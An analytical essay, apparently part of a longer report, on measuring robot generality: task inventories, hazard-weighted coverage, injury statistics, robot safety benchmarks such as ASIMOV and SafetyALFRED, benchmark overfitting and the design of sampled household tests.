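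A claim about what share of an inventory a model can do also requires knowing how the tested tasks relate to that inventory. If the 16 workflows had been a random sample of the 5,070 candidates, failing all 16 would show with 95% confidence that a model could do fewer than about 17% of the candidates in simulation. Without random selection, the result applies only to those 16. AA-Robotics-Sim cannot support a coverage claim because its tasks do not come from an inventory.

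BEHAVIOR-1K could support a measure of generality if somebody tested a robot on all 1,000 activities. The result would be the share of those activities, equally weighted, that the robot can do in simulation. It would not be a share of housework, because the list leaves out how much time people spend on each activity. BEHAVIOR-100 is closer to a measure of housework than its larger successor, because its mix of activities follows American time-use diaries. However, it includes only activities that a 2021 simulator could represent, and its 100 activities leave most less common ones untested.

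## Weighting tasks by hazard

A hazard weight reflects how likely and how severe harm is when a task goes wrong, so leaving a hot iron face down on a newspaper would count more than folding a towel badly. Weighting tasks by time, wages or employment would not capture this difference.

### Risk as a weight

Safety engineers commonly express the risk of a task as a product of three numbers:

risk = how often someone does the task × the chance that an attempt fails × the severity of the harm

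If a family cooks twice a day and one attempt in 100 causes harm with a severity score of 3, the risk is 2 × 0.01 × 3, or 0.06 units of harm a day. A tester can use this number as the task's weight in the coverage formula.

The invented household has no measured failure rates, so the simplest assumption is that every minute of housework is equally likely to go wrong. A task's weight is then its minutes times its severity score. The scores here are 3 for cooking, 10 for lifting the frail person and 1 for everything else.

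| Task | Minutes a day | Severity | Weight | Can the robot do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 40 | 3 | 120 | No |
| Laundry | 10 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Washing-up | 10 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| Taking out rubbish | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Lifting a frail person | 3 | 10 | 30 | No |

The weights add up to 172, and the tasks the robot can do account for 22 of that. Weighting tasks by hazard instead of time lowers its coverage from 34% to 13%, because it does only the safest ones. If a minute of lifting were five times as likely to go wrong as a minute of anything else, coverage would be 8%.

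A severity score is an average over many possible outcomes. Suppose 98 of every 100 cooking failures only ruin a meal (severity 1), and the other two burn somebody or start a fire (severity 100). The average is about 3, which makes cooking look slightly worse than laundry, although the two rare accidents cause two-thirds of the total harm.

### Sparing a worker and endangering a bystander

A task can be hazardous to the person who does it now, or to the people around a robot that takes it over. Someone cleaning the windows of a tower block could fall to their death, but if a robot fell onto a closed street, the fall would mostly damage the robot. Bathing a baby hardly ever injures the parent, but a robot's mistake could drown the child. A high hazard weight is therefore a reason to automate window cleaning soon but to wait before automating bathing, and a single score does not show which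 reason applies. Lifting a frail person is hazardous in both ways, since carers hurt their backs and the people they lift can fall.

The coverage formula also leaves out the harm a robot causes, because a failed attempt scores zero, the same as a task the robot never tries. Suppose the household's robot learns to lift the frail person and succeeds nine times in ten. Its hazard-weighted coverage rises from 13% to 28%. If the three minutes are three one-minute lifts, the robot also fails about once every three days, and some of those failures would be falls.

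The two meanings therefore need two separate numbers:

- **Harm spared** is how often people do the task, times the chance that they get hurt, times the severity of their injuries. Adding this up over the tasks a robot can take over shows how much injury it could prevent.
- **Harm caused** is how often the robot does the task, times its own failure rate, times the severity for anyone nearby. This total can only grow as the robot takes on more tasks, and a robot that does nothing scores a perfect zero.

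A tester could subtract the second from the first if both were in the same units. Waymo's comparisons of its crashes with those of human drivers come close to this. Neither number exists yet for housework.

### Records of who gets hurt

American statistics offer four starting points for hazard weights.

| Source | What it records | What a hazard weight still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII) | Nonfatal cases that employers report, by industry and type of case | The task the worker was doing, and any unpaid work |
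| Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries (CFOI) | All fatal work injuries | Enough deaths to estimate a rate for rare jobs |
| National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) | Injuries treated at about 100 hospital emergency departments, with a short description of each | The time people spent on the activity, and injuries treated at home |
| O\*NET | Ratings of working conditions, such as exposure to heights or contaminants | How often the conditions lead to harm, and in which tasks |

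Private employers recorded 2.4 million injuries and illnesses in 2025, or 2.3 for every 100 full-time workers (Gelman, *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters*, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,070 deaths from work injuries in 2024, or 3.3 for every 100,000 full-time workers (*National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024*, 2026). At 2,000 hours a year per worker, that is one recorded injury or illness every 87,000 hours of work and one death every 61 million.

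These rates determine how much evidence a safety claim needs. By the rule of three, a fleet of robots would have to work about 260,000 hours without injuring anyone to show that it injures people less often than the average job does. A hundred robots working 20 hours a day could do that in just over four months. Showing the same for deaths would take them about 250 years. The comparison is loose because the average includes desk jobs and the official figures count only harm to workers, while a robot could harm anyone nearby.

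NEISS is the only one of the four that covers accidents at home. Combined with time-use diaries, it could give an injury rate per hour. If 300,000 Americans a year (an invented number) went to hospital after hurting themselves while preparing food, the rate over roughly 58 billion hours of cooking would be about five injuries per million hours. The same calculation for laundry would show how much more dangerous cooking is.

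O\*NET is unusual in having a rating for the second meaning of hazard. Workers rate how serious the result would usually be if they made a mistake they could not easily correct. But this rating, like O\*NET's other ratings of working conditions, covers the whole occupation.

The records cover harm that people suffer or cause while doing the work, which is a poor guide to what happens when a robot does it. Some hazards disappear, since a robot cannot catch a virus. Nursing and residential care facilities reported 60% fewer illnesses in 2025 than in 2024 because respiratory cases fell from 21,200 to 5,100, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Injuries there hardly changed. A hazard weight based on illness would have dropped by more than half in a year, although residents needed the same care.

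Robots also introduce new hazards. A humanoid that loses power may fall on the person beside it, whereas a carer who feels faint can sit down. A faulty software update could also cause the same mistake in thousands of robots on the same day, while people make most of their mistakes separately.

Data on robot accidents are too thin to fill the gap. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that accident statistics are hard to find, even though factories were using more than 2.4 million industrial robots at the time. It cites a Finnish study in which most accidents happened inside the robot's working area, when the robot moved in a way the worker did not expect. Even a normal movement could surprise an inattentive operator. None of the American sources has an obvious equivalent for this kind of accident, because tools such as brooms don't move by themselves.

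Surgery has better records. American regulators received 10,624 reports about surgical robots between 2000 and 2013, including 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, over more than 1.75 million procedures. That is about one reported injury in every 1,260 procedures. But surgeons control these robots, so the rate is weak evidence about the safety of autonomous ones.

### Dull, dirty and dangerous

Roboticists often justify their work by saying that robots should take over "dull, dirty and dangerous" jobs. Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues examined 919 robotics publications from 1980 to 2024 that use the phrase in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (2026). Only 25 of the publications (2.7%) defined any of the three words, and 80 (8.7%) named a specific job. The most common examples were pilots, soldiers and farmers. The RAI Institute, where the researchers work, described the findings in an IEEE Spectrum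 article, *What Makes a Job Dull, Dirty, or Dangerous?* (2026).

Nakajima and colleagues took definitions from social science. Dull work is repetitive and gives workers little autonomy. Dirty work carries a physical, social or moral stigma, so it includes the work of prison officers and debt collectors as well as refuse collectors. Dangerous work results in injury or a risk of harm. Only the last of these concerns hazard, and official statistics measure it badly. Some studies estimate that administrative records miss up to 70% of injuries at work, for several reasons:

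- Workers may be afraid to tell a supervisor about an injury.
- Many systems count an injury only if the worker takes time off, which some cannot afford.
- Some workers get treatment outside the workers' compensation system.
- People may not connect a health problem with their job.

Gelman, a workers' compensation lawyer, has similar doubts about the latest American figures. The 2025 total is the lowest since the series began in 2003, and he questions whether the people and systems that produce it can still track what happens in warehouses and nursing homes.

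Undercounting injuries distorts hazard weights only if the share of cases missed differs between jobs, because weights matter only in proportion to one another. American refuse collectors have a recorded rate of injury and illness 3.6 times the national average. If 70% of their cases went unrecorded but only 40% of everyone else's did, the true ratio would be 7.2.

Small occupations cause a different problem, because a single death can greatly change their fatality rate for the year. In most years no elephant trainer dies at work. If there were 500 trainers and one died, the rate for that year would be 200 deaths per 100,000, about 60 times the national rate. Nakajima and colleagues therefore recommend using several sources and long-term trends.

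They also point out that few injury statistics are broken down by work activity, as weighting a task list requires. The rate for refuse collectors combines injuries from lifting bins, driving and unloading the truck. Research on workplace safety has also concentrated on industries that employ mostly men, such as construction. Caring and service jobs, where most workers are women, more often cause muscle and joint disorders from repetitive work and long hours of standing. Weights based on deaths and falls would give these jobs too little importance.

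Removing a danger can also take away something workers value. American safety officials recommend refuse trucks with a mechanical arm, which protects collectors' backs. But such a truck needs only a driver with a joystick, and refuse collectors say they enjoy the variety of the work and the company of their crew. Whether workers would welcome a robot therefore depends on more than the harm it prevents, and Nakajima and colleagues recommend asking them.

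### ASIMOV: turning injury reports into test questions

Google DeepMind uses injury records to test whether AI models recognise danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called ASIMOV. For the injury tests, a language model rewrote 338,265 NEISS cases from 2023 as everyday situations, mostly from the injured person's point of view, and proposed actions that would make an injury more or less likely. The model being tested has to judge which actions are undesirable. In one example, a school caretaker who has just mopped a corridor and is in a hurry can either put out warning signs or leave without them.

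Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, both now old models, each agreed with the reference answers about 90% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Adding written rules raised Gemini's agreement to 94.7%. People had labelled only 163 of the instructions in this test set, so chance could explain differences of a few points. Many of the questions are also easy, such as whether to leave the guard off a vegetable slicer.

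*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) made the questions harder in ASIMOV-2.0. One model writes a scenario from a hospital report and proposes an action, and a second model criticises the draft until the quality is high enough. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from their grandmother's case in their mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother. The model being tested has to name the most likely injury, rate its severity, identify how the action changes the risk, and rate the severity again after the action. Five people answered each question, and the researchers discarded scenarios where the answers differed too much.

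The benchmark has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 pictures. Each picture comes with a rule about the robot's body, such as a maximum load.

| What the model had to do | Result for leading models, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the most likely type of injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct on average |
| Judge whether the injury would be highly severe | 88.7% correct on average |
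| Say how a proposed action changes the risk | 74% correct |
| Rate the severity after the action | 66% correct |
| Point only at objects that the robot's rules allow | Broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much better at recognising a danger than at judging what to do about it. They were worse still when they had to combine a picture with the limits of a particular robot. In the videos, the models also had to find the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of that moment in 56% of them, a margin slightly longer than a cup takes to fall a metre.

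These scores are not weighted by hazard. Jindal and colleagues rebalanced the cases so that common types of injury did not dominate, and raters judged 139 of the 319 scenarios (44%) to be severe. Rebalancing is a sensible way to test for rare dangers, but it means that a model that scores 92% would not necessarily recognise 92% of the dangers in a home. NEISS contains accidents that people had without robots, so the questions include few of the hazards that robots create. Jindal and colleagues argue that waiting for reports of accidents caused by AI-controlled machines would yield little data and involve serious harm to people.

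The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with a new family of robot models (Parada 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). It tests a model that supervises a robot by giving instructions to a second model that moves it. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the supervising model must refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop if hardware fails or a person comes too close, withhold tasks the robot probably can't do, and ask a person when instructions are unclear. These tests are closer to a robot's actual decisions than multiple-choice questions are. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the supervising model stopped a humanoid when someone was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear.

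Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), reports significant gains on safety tests but forbids using the model for safety-critical tasks, including healthcare and anything where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. That would rule out lifting a frail person, and probably cooking.

### What answering questions leaves untested

A model that recognises a hazard when asked may fail to act on it while doing another task. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts hazards in simulated kitchens, such as a phone in the sink where the robot is about to wash a knife. It tests eleven models both by asking them whether the scene is dangerous and by having them choose the robot's next action.

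Given a written description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of the hazards but dealt with only 60.1%. For trip hazards, it identified 77% and dealt with 12%. With camera images alone, it identified 52.5% and dealt with 33.1%. The researchers consider these results a best case because they gave the model a correct record of all the earlier steps and each hazard had only one right response.

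A robot can choose the right action and still fail to carry it out, for example by dropping a pan it has correctly decided to move off the heat. Question-and-answer tests leave out its grip strength, its reaction time and what it does when a child runs into the room, because testers can observe these only while the robot is acting.

### What the safety standards cover

Existing standards deal mainly with physical limits. Jindal and colleagues drew on two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO): ISO 10218-1, which covers industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, which covers the power and force of robots that work beside people. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests language models on five safety rules based on ISO thresholds. It leaves rules that depend on context, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first, for future work. A robot that obeys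 every limit on speed and force could still cause harm, for example by handing a toddler a hot drink.

Standards for humanoids are still in preparation. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a guide for Robot Magazine examined five planned ISO documents on humanoids and legged robots and found that none had been published. China's industry ministry has proposed at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including methods for grading what robots can do (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, with less on standards or cybersecurity.

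ISO 13849-1, an older standard for machinery, sets how reliable a safety function such as an emergency stop must be. Engineers determine which of five levels, from a to e, is required by asking whether the likely injury is slight or serious, whether people are exposed rarely or often, and whether they could get out of the way. The simple risk formula leaves out the last question, which matters a great deal for someone who cannot stand up unaided.

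### Are severity scores too subjective?

One objection to hazard weights is that somebody has to make up the severity scores. No measurement shows that a failed lift is ten times as bad as a failed load of washing. The household robot's coverage is 13%, but it falls to 5% if the score for lifting is raised to 100, and rises to 24% if the score for cooking is instead lowered to 1. A company could therefore choose scores that favor its robot. The minutes people spend on each task, by contrast, come from a survey that anyone can check.

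But leaving severity out is also a judgement, because weighting by time alone treats every task as equally severe. A minute of lifting a frail person then counts the same as a minute of folding towels. Hardly anyone believes that, and the survey that measured the minutes does not support it. The objection is a good reason to have people other than the robot's maker set the severity scores, and to publish them.

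It also helps to work out when the hazard scores change a decision. Suppose a rival robot can only lift people. Weighted by time, it covers 5% of the household's work, while the robot that does three chores covers 34%. Weighted by hazard, the rival covers 17% and the three-chore robot covers 13%. The rival covers more of the hazard whenever lifting scores more than 7.3, whatever the score for cooking. People who disagree about whether lifting should score 10 or 50 can therefore still agree that the rival covers more of the hazard.

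### Reporting hazard classes separately

A tester can avoid most of this argument by sorting tasks into classes, as ISO 13849-1 does, and reporting coverage by time within each.

| Hazard class | Tasks | Minutes a day | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Laundry, washing-up, rubbish | 22 | 100% |
| Medium | Cooking | 40 | 0% |
| High | Lifting a frail person | 3 | 0% |

Reporting results by hazard class still requires a decision about where each class begins, but it avoids having to decide how many loads of washing equal one fall. The table also shows that the robot does all of the safe work and none of the rest, which the 13% figure alone does not show. A company can still advertise the top row and leave out the others, so the classes are useful only if they appear together.

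Reporting results separately for each hazard class seems better than giving a single hazard-weighted figure, as long as the classes reflect harm to people near the robot and a separate table shows the harm that workers are spared. For a high-hazard task such as lifting a person at home, a success rate is not enough, because the household would also want to know how often the robot might drop someone. At three lifts a day, showing that it would do so less than once in ten years takes about 33,000 consecutive lifts without a drop.

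## Breadth of tasks and the ability to learn new ones

Suppose a robot passed tests like these and covered 95% of a good inventory, in every hazard class. Its maker would want to call it general, and the argument would go like this:

1. A robot is general to the extent that it can do the physical tasks people do.
2. Its score on the listed tasks shows how well it does them outside the test.
3. People want a robot in order to have those tasks done.
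4. The list still describes people's activities when the robot is in use.
5. The list leaves out no ability that matters.

If all five premises are true, high coverage shows generality. Each premise is open to an objection, though some objections are more serious than others.

### Buying skills one at a time

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a machine's ability to do many tasks doesn't show that it can learn new ones. The first premise seems plausible because the inference works for people. Someone who can cook, rewire a lamp and drive a van had to learn all three, so that person could probably learn something else.

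Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Developers can give a system skill at almost any single task by writing the solution into the software or adding training data. Chollet's extreme example is a table that pairs a huge number of situations with actions and handles a new situation by copying the action for the nearest match. With unlimited data, the table could master any video game but would be useless for anything else. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

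By this reasoning, a robot trained specifically on every task in an inventory would get full marks but might be unable to learn anything else. Collecting the data to train one looks cheap. Most of the everyday challenges that Physical Intelligence's robots attempted in late 2025 took under nine hours of data each, according to the company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Nine hours for each of O\*NET's 18,838 tasks comes to about 170,000 hours, or roughly $3 million in wages at $18 an hour. For comparison, Figure has committed $3.5 billion of computing to training Helix, according to the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

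The sum is a rough lower limit. It leaves out the cost of the robots, and today's grippers cannot do some tasks however many hours an operator spends on them. The nine hours also produced an average success rate of only 52%. Benjie Holson, the roboticist who set the challenges, told Scientific American that each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times more data. Two such steps would raise the cost to about $300 million, which a large company could still afford.

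Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the only goal is to perform the specified task. A family that wants 30 particular chores done has no reason to care how the robot learned them. But a claim of general robotic autonomy covers most physical tasks, and nobody can list every rare task and unusual version of a common task in advance. The claim therefore implies some ability to learn, so the first premise is false as it stands.

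*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue written in response to Chollet's definition, questions whether intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence. The dispute matters little for robots, because a household needs its robot to learn new chores whether or not that ability counts as intelligence.

Task lists still have a use under Chollet's account, because he holds that a system is general only relative to some scope of tasks, and that the choice of scope is subjective. An inventory is a reasonable way to fix the scope, as long as the tester also measures how efficiently a robot learns the tasks in it.

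### Two robots with equal coverage

Two hypothetical robots can each do 400 of the 1,000 tasks on a public list, so each covers 40% of the list if all tasks count equally. The first can learn any task from nine hours of demonstrations, and its maker has paid for demonstrations of 400 tasks. The second works from spoken instructions without demonstrations, but can do only 400 of the listed tasks. A tester then gives both robots 100 new tasks that neither maker has seen.

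| | Needs nine hours per task | Needs no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of 1,000 tasks | 40% | 40% |
| Demonstrations behind that score | 3,600 hours | None |
| 100 new tasks, attempted immediately | 0% | About 40% |
| Same 100 tasks, after nine hours of demonstrations each | 100% | At least 40% |

Both robots have the same coverage of the public list, and only the new tasks and the record of training data show the difference between them. Which robot is better also depends on how much data the tester allows, so it would help to publish coverage for several amounts of data, such as no demonstrations, one demonstration and nine hours of demonstrations.

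For common chores, the need for demonstrations may hardly matter to a buyer. The first robot's maker could add the other 600 tasks with 5,400 hours of demonstrations, at about $97,000 in wages. That is less than $10 a robot for a fleet of 10,000, if the skills transfer between homes. But the cost of teaching a task that only one family needs can't be spread across a fleet. In the household with 1,000 kinds of task, a new kind still turned up about every three days after 500 days. At nine hours of demonstrations each, the new tasks would take three hours a day, more than the average American spends on household activities.

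Skild AI, which develops robot foundation models, has run a similar experiment. Its *Introducing S1*, published in August 2026, compares two models trained on the same 100,000 hours of data. One takes its instructions as text, and the other takes them as a video of someone doing the task. The video model's network doesn't change when it gets a new task, so it learns the task only from the video. On tasks from the training data, the success rates were 89% for text and 96% for video, according to eesel AI's *Skild AI S1*. On tasks not in the training data, they were 9% and 66%.

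The text model needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match the video model's performance with one. With 2,000 demonstrations it reached 86% and overtook the video model, so here too the better model depends on how much data is available. Skild chose the unseen tasks itself and scored individual steps, and a person put things right after each failure. If each step succeeded 66% of the time, a robot that never retried would finish a ten-step task less than 2% of the time. S1 often retries, so its real rate is probably higher.

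Other groups report fast learning too. *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) describes a research team that taught robots a thousand tasks in a day, with one demonstration per task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) reports that a robot never trained on laundry folded a T-shirt as well as expert operators did on their first try by remote control.

A robot that does a task with "no demonstrations" usually has some relevant experience, because the task may be in its pretraining data. Each of Figure's chores made up at most 1.90% of Index, but 腾讯科技 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or about 353,000 hours a week, so a single week's recordings could include as much as 6,700 hours of one chore. Engineers can also build in the skills a task needs. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a language model directed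 a humanoid that tidied an unfamiliar kitchen without any data from that kitchen, but the model chose from a library of ready-made skills such as picking things up and opening drawers. A fair account of training would include the hours of demonstrations, the engineers' work and a search of the pretraining data for the test tasks.

A test of ability can also require learning. For cooking, Rivière and Denain required that a robot able to make two kinds of sandwich learn a third from fewer than ten demonstrations. In February 2026 no robot had shown this. Six months later S1 cooked a pancake after watching one video, but Skild has not reported it making the sandwich, pasta and salad that Rivière and Denain include in their definition of cooking.

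### Training for the test

A public list also shows developers what to practise. Epoch AI uses "benchmaxxing" in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* for the extreme case, in which developers raise a test score while the ability it should measure lags behind.

Holson's challenges show how quickly this can happen. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within about three months by collecting data for each task. Holson had expected the hardest ones to take a year or more, and responded with a second list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, which includes catching a thrown egg, putting on a duvet cover, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. Physical Intelligence's result was fair, since an outsider had chosen the tasks and nobody had specified how the robots should learn them. But a company's success on a list it has trained for is weak evidence of how its robots will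 do on the next one. Holson had warned from the start, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, that a robot that can fold laundry can't necessarily do anything else.

Publishing the list does less harm if it is long and the tester picks from it at random. If a developer has trained its robot on 400 of 1,000 tasks and the tester draws 50, the robot will pass about 20, or 40%, which matches the share of the full list it can do. The only way to prepare for such a draw is to cover more of the list. A robot that can do 18,838 tasks is useful however it learned them.

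The greater danger is that the robot learns the particular kitchen, lock or towel in the test. Keeping these secret helps, but is hard because the robot's cameras record them. After the first test, the developer can study the recordings unless the tester controls them.

A test stays useful for longer if it uses fresh instances of its tasks, such as a different home for each trial or a new scene generated by a simulator. Chollet cautions that new levels from a known generator still test only one kind of variation, and that a developer with the generator can produce unlimited training data from it. This applies to BEHAVIOR-1K's simulator. New instances of a known task therefore test whether a robot copes with variety, but testing its ability to learn requires kinds of task that the developer has not seen.

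People can also supply a variety of tasks. RoboArena, a community service for comparing robot policies, relies on volunteers to run and judge the trials, and *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* notes that crowdsourced requests make it harder to tune a policy to the test. But *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as judges and often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. A team that dropped the comparisons its policy was losing could move up the ranking without cheating in any single trial. Whoever runs the test should therefore publish the number of unfinished comparisons.

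### Clean plates without washing up

Human task lists describe work as people do it, with two hands, at sinks and counters of a convenient height. A machine may make the task unnecessary, as a dishwasher does by cleaning plates without scrubbing them at a sink.

A task is an activity on the list, and a need is the result somebody wants from it. A dishwasher that cuts the invented household's washing-up from ten minutes to four has met 60% of that need by time, although it can't do anything else. Adding up the needs met would therefore make a kitchen full of appliances look fairly general. Thermomix, a cooking machine that Rivière and Denain distinguish from their robots, would score well on the need for dinner.

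Scoring whether a household's needs are met shows how much work is left for people, but a claim about one robot requires scoring what that robot does. Even so, it seems best to define each task by its result, so that a robot gets credit for clean plates in the cupboard whether it washes them by hand or loads the dishwasher. A robot that can only use a dishwasher should then fail the task in homes without one, because the claim is about ordinary places.

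Firms can go further and redesign the whole workplace. Staples Canada replaced the conveyors in its largest distribution centre, which handles nearly half of its national online orders, with robots. Any work of clearing jams or lifting boxes off the belts presumably disappeared without a robot learning to do it. A coverage figure based on the old task list would not include the tasks eliminated this way. That is a serious omission in a job forecast, but it is correct when measuring how general the robots are, because the company changed the building to suit them.

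A robot can also do a listed task without meeting the need behind it. A carer who helps someone bathe may notice a new bruise or find out that the person hasn't been eating. If the list has only "help with bathing", a robot that washes people safely but notices none of this gets full marks. The third premise is therefore only roughly true, and it is weakest for care, where people often want more than the listed task.

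### New jobs and old lists

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) linked eight decades of new job titles to census records and found that most current employment in the United States is in job specialties introduced since 1940. They note that earlier research on automation had mostly treated the set of human tasks as "finite and static".

If more than half of workers in 2018 were in specialties that had appeared over the previous 78 years, and these had appeared at a steady rate, a list that was never updated would stop covering roughly 0.9% of employment a year. After ten years, it would lack the specialties of at least 8% of workers. Anthropic's estimate of robots' progress works out at about half a percentage point of physical work a year, so a list could become outdated faster than robots improve.

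The comparison is rough, because a new job title doesn't always mean new physical work. Someone who fits solar panels climbs ladders, carries heavy sheets and drills into roofs, much as a roofer does. An old title can also cover new work, as with nursing, which has changed a great deal since 1940. Lists of household tasks probably go out of date more slowly than lists of occupational ones.

If coverage is always measured against the 2026 task list, a robot could eventually reach 100% while people worked full days at tasks that were not on it. But updating the list can lower a robot's coverage even though the robot has lost no skill. Keeping the task weights fixed doesn't solve this, because new tasks still need to be added to the list.

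The new entries are useful for testing the ability to learn. Developers could not have trained for a task before it existed, so a tester who tries robots on the additions before publishing them gets a clean measure of learning. Chollet counts people's ability to handle situations that no earlier human faced as a sign of generality, and most American workers are now in specialties that did not exist in 1940. A robot that needs nine hours of demonstrations per task could keep up with the 338 statements that O\*NET proposes to add or revise with about 3,000 hours of demonstrations, a manageable amount, while a robot that couldn't learn would fall behind every year.

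### Acts missing from every human list

Chollet points out that tests of human intelligence contain only tasks that people can do. Inventories of human activity have the same limit, so they can miss things that robots do. Rivière and Denain describe drones that inspect the inside of boilers, an underwater robot that works at depths of up to 300 metres, and a helicopter that flew 72 times on Mars. These abilities don't matter much to general robotic autonomy, which concerns the tasks people do and so doesn't require a robot to fly on Mars.

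The ability score for any task stops at 1, so a robot that runs faster than any human gets no more credit for a running errand than one that jogs. The difference matters more for safety, because a faster robot could do more harm to someone in its way. At a competition in August 2026, two humanoids beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record and then crashed into a padded wall, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. The faster one took 9.39 seconds, an average of about 38 kilometres an hour.

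O\*NET also leaves out harmful acts such as burglary or following someone home, because it describes lawful jobs. Hazard weights don't fill the gap, because they measure the harm when a useful task goes wrong, and a robot that breaks in through a window for its user has done what the user wanted. Two robots could have identical coverage in every hazard class even if only one could pick a lock. Some harms also depend on abilities that people lack. Anyone with the right file could give a burglar's skill to thousands of robots at once, while a human burglar has to teach an accomplice.

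The fifth premise therefore fails, and better weights can't fix it. Testers have to look for such abilities directly. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team does something similar by testing how well language models control robots, starting with simple settings. The models handled objects far better when they worked through a pretrained vision-language-action model than when they controlled the robot themselves. The strongest language models already improved results on tasks that the pretrained model couldn't do alone, which testing either model separately would not have shown.

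The ability to learn makes the problem harder. An inspector could check the skills of a robot trained only on specific tasks one by one, because its maker has a record of the training. No such record exists for a robot that copies whatever it sees in a video, and the video could show someone disabling a smoke alarm. The flexibility that Chollet's account rewards also increases the number of harmful acts a robot could perform. Testers would need a separate list of acts a robot must refuse, written with people who know about crime, abuse and sabotage, and they would also have to test variations not on the list.

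## Using a task list to organise capability and safety tests

Testers can use a task list to decide which tasks to try, how many of each kind to include, and how to add up the results, but it can't reveal every harmful thing a robot could do. The example below uses the household with 1,000 kinds of task, where each kind's frequency is proportional to one over its rank. The robot and its results are invented.

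### Sixty tasks from a thousand

The tester first fixes the denominator, which is the set of physical chores that people could hand over to someone else, each weighted by how often it comes up. The weights don't change until the results are out. The tester then sorts the chores by frequency for the capability test and by hazard for the safety test.

Suppose a tester can afford 60 tasks with 50 trials each, or 3,000 trials in total. The ten most common chores make up 39% of everything the household does, so the tester includes them all. The tester draws the other 50 at random from three groups of chores, with more frequent chores more likely to be drawn. Within each group, a plain average over the drawn chores then estimates the group's average weighted by frequency.

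| Group | Share of occurrences | Kinds tested | Average success | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 most common kinds | 39% | 10 | 85% | 81–89% |
| Next 90 | 30% | 20 | 70% | 56–84% |
| Next 300 | 18% | 15 | 45% | 28–62% |
| Last 600 | 12% | 15 | 20% | 3–37% |
| Whole list | 100% | 60 | 65% | 59–71% |

The ranges assume that success rates within a group typically differ from the group's average by about 30 percentage points.

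Test homes also need to be chosen at random. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a range of real settings, including objects, their positions, lighting and backgrounds, and estimates the success rate across that range. A tester could randomly select 50 occupied homes from several regions and have the robot attempt each task once in each home, using the household's own plates and bedding.

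Using fewer homes would save rent but weaken the evidence. If the tester used ten homes five times each, and the robot always did the same thing in the same home, the 50 trials would provide only as much evidence as ten. According to a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 72%, and five out of ten with any rate from 24% to 76%.

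Trials within a single visit can also affect one another, since a robot that washes up leaves a wet worktop for the next task. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, doesn't reset the scene between jobs, so it advises testers to treat the whole run as one observation or otherwise allow for the dependence. The equivalent unit in the household plan is a home visit, and the plan has 50 visits.

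The tester also has to publish the ability criterion before the first visit. It could require that one frozen version of the software does every task without a remote operator, and that the robot finishes each whole task in at most three times the time a competent person takes. The tester keeps 15 of the 60 tasks secret so that developers cannot practise them.

### What 3,000 trials can establish

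The household's robot succeeds at about 65% of the tasks that come up, and the true figure is probably between 59% and 71%. Most of that uncertainty comes from which tasks the tester happened to draw. Unlimited trials of the same 60 tasks would shrink the margin of error only from about six percentage points to five. If the tester kept 50 trials for each of the ten most common tasks and ran the other 2,500 on 250 further tasks, ten on each, the margin would be about three points.

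*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, makes the same point about claims that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects, for which the number of objects matters, not the number of attempts. The drawback is that preparing 250 different chores in somebody's home takes far longer than repeating 60.

The plan gives much less information about any one task. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials to draw conclusions about a single task. With 50 trials, 25 successes put the true success rate between 37% and 63%. Even 50 successes show only that the robot fails less than about 6% of the time. Establishing 95% reliability takes 59 trials without a failure.

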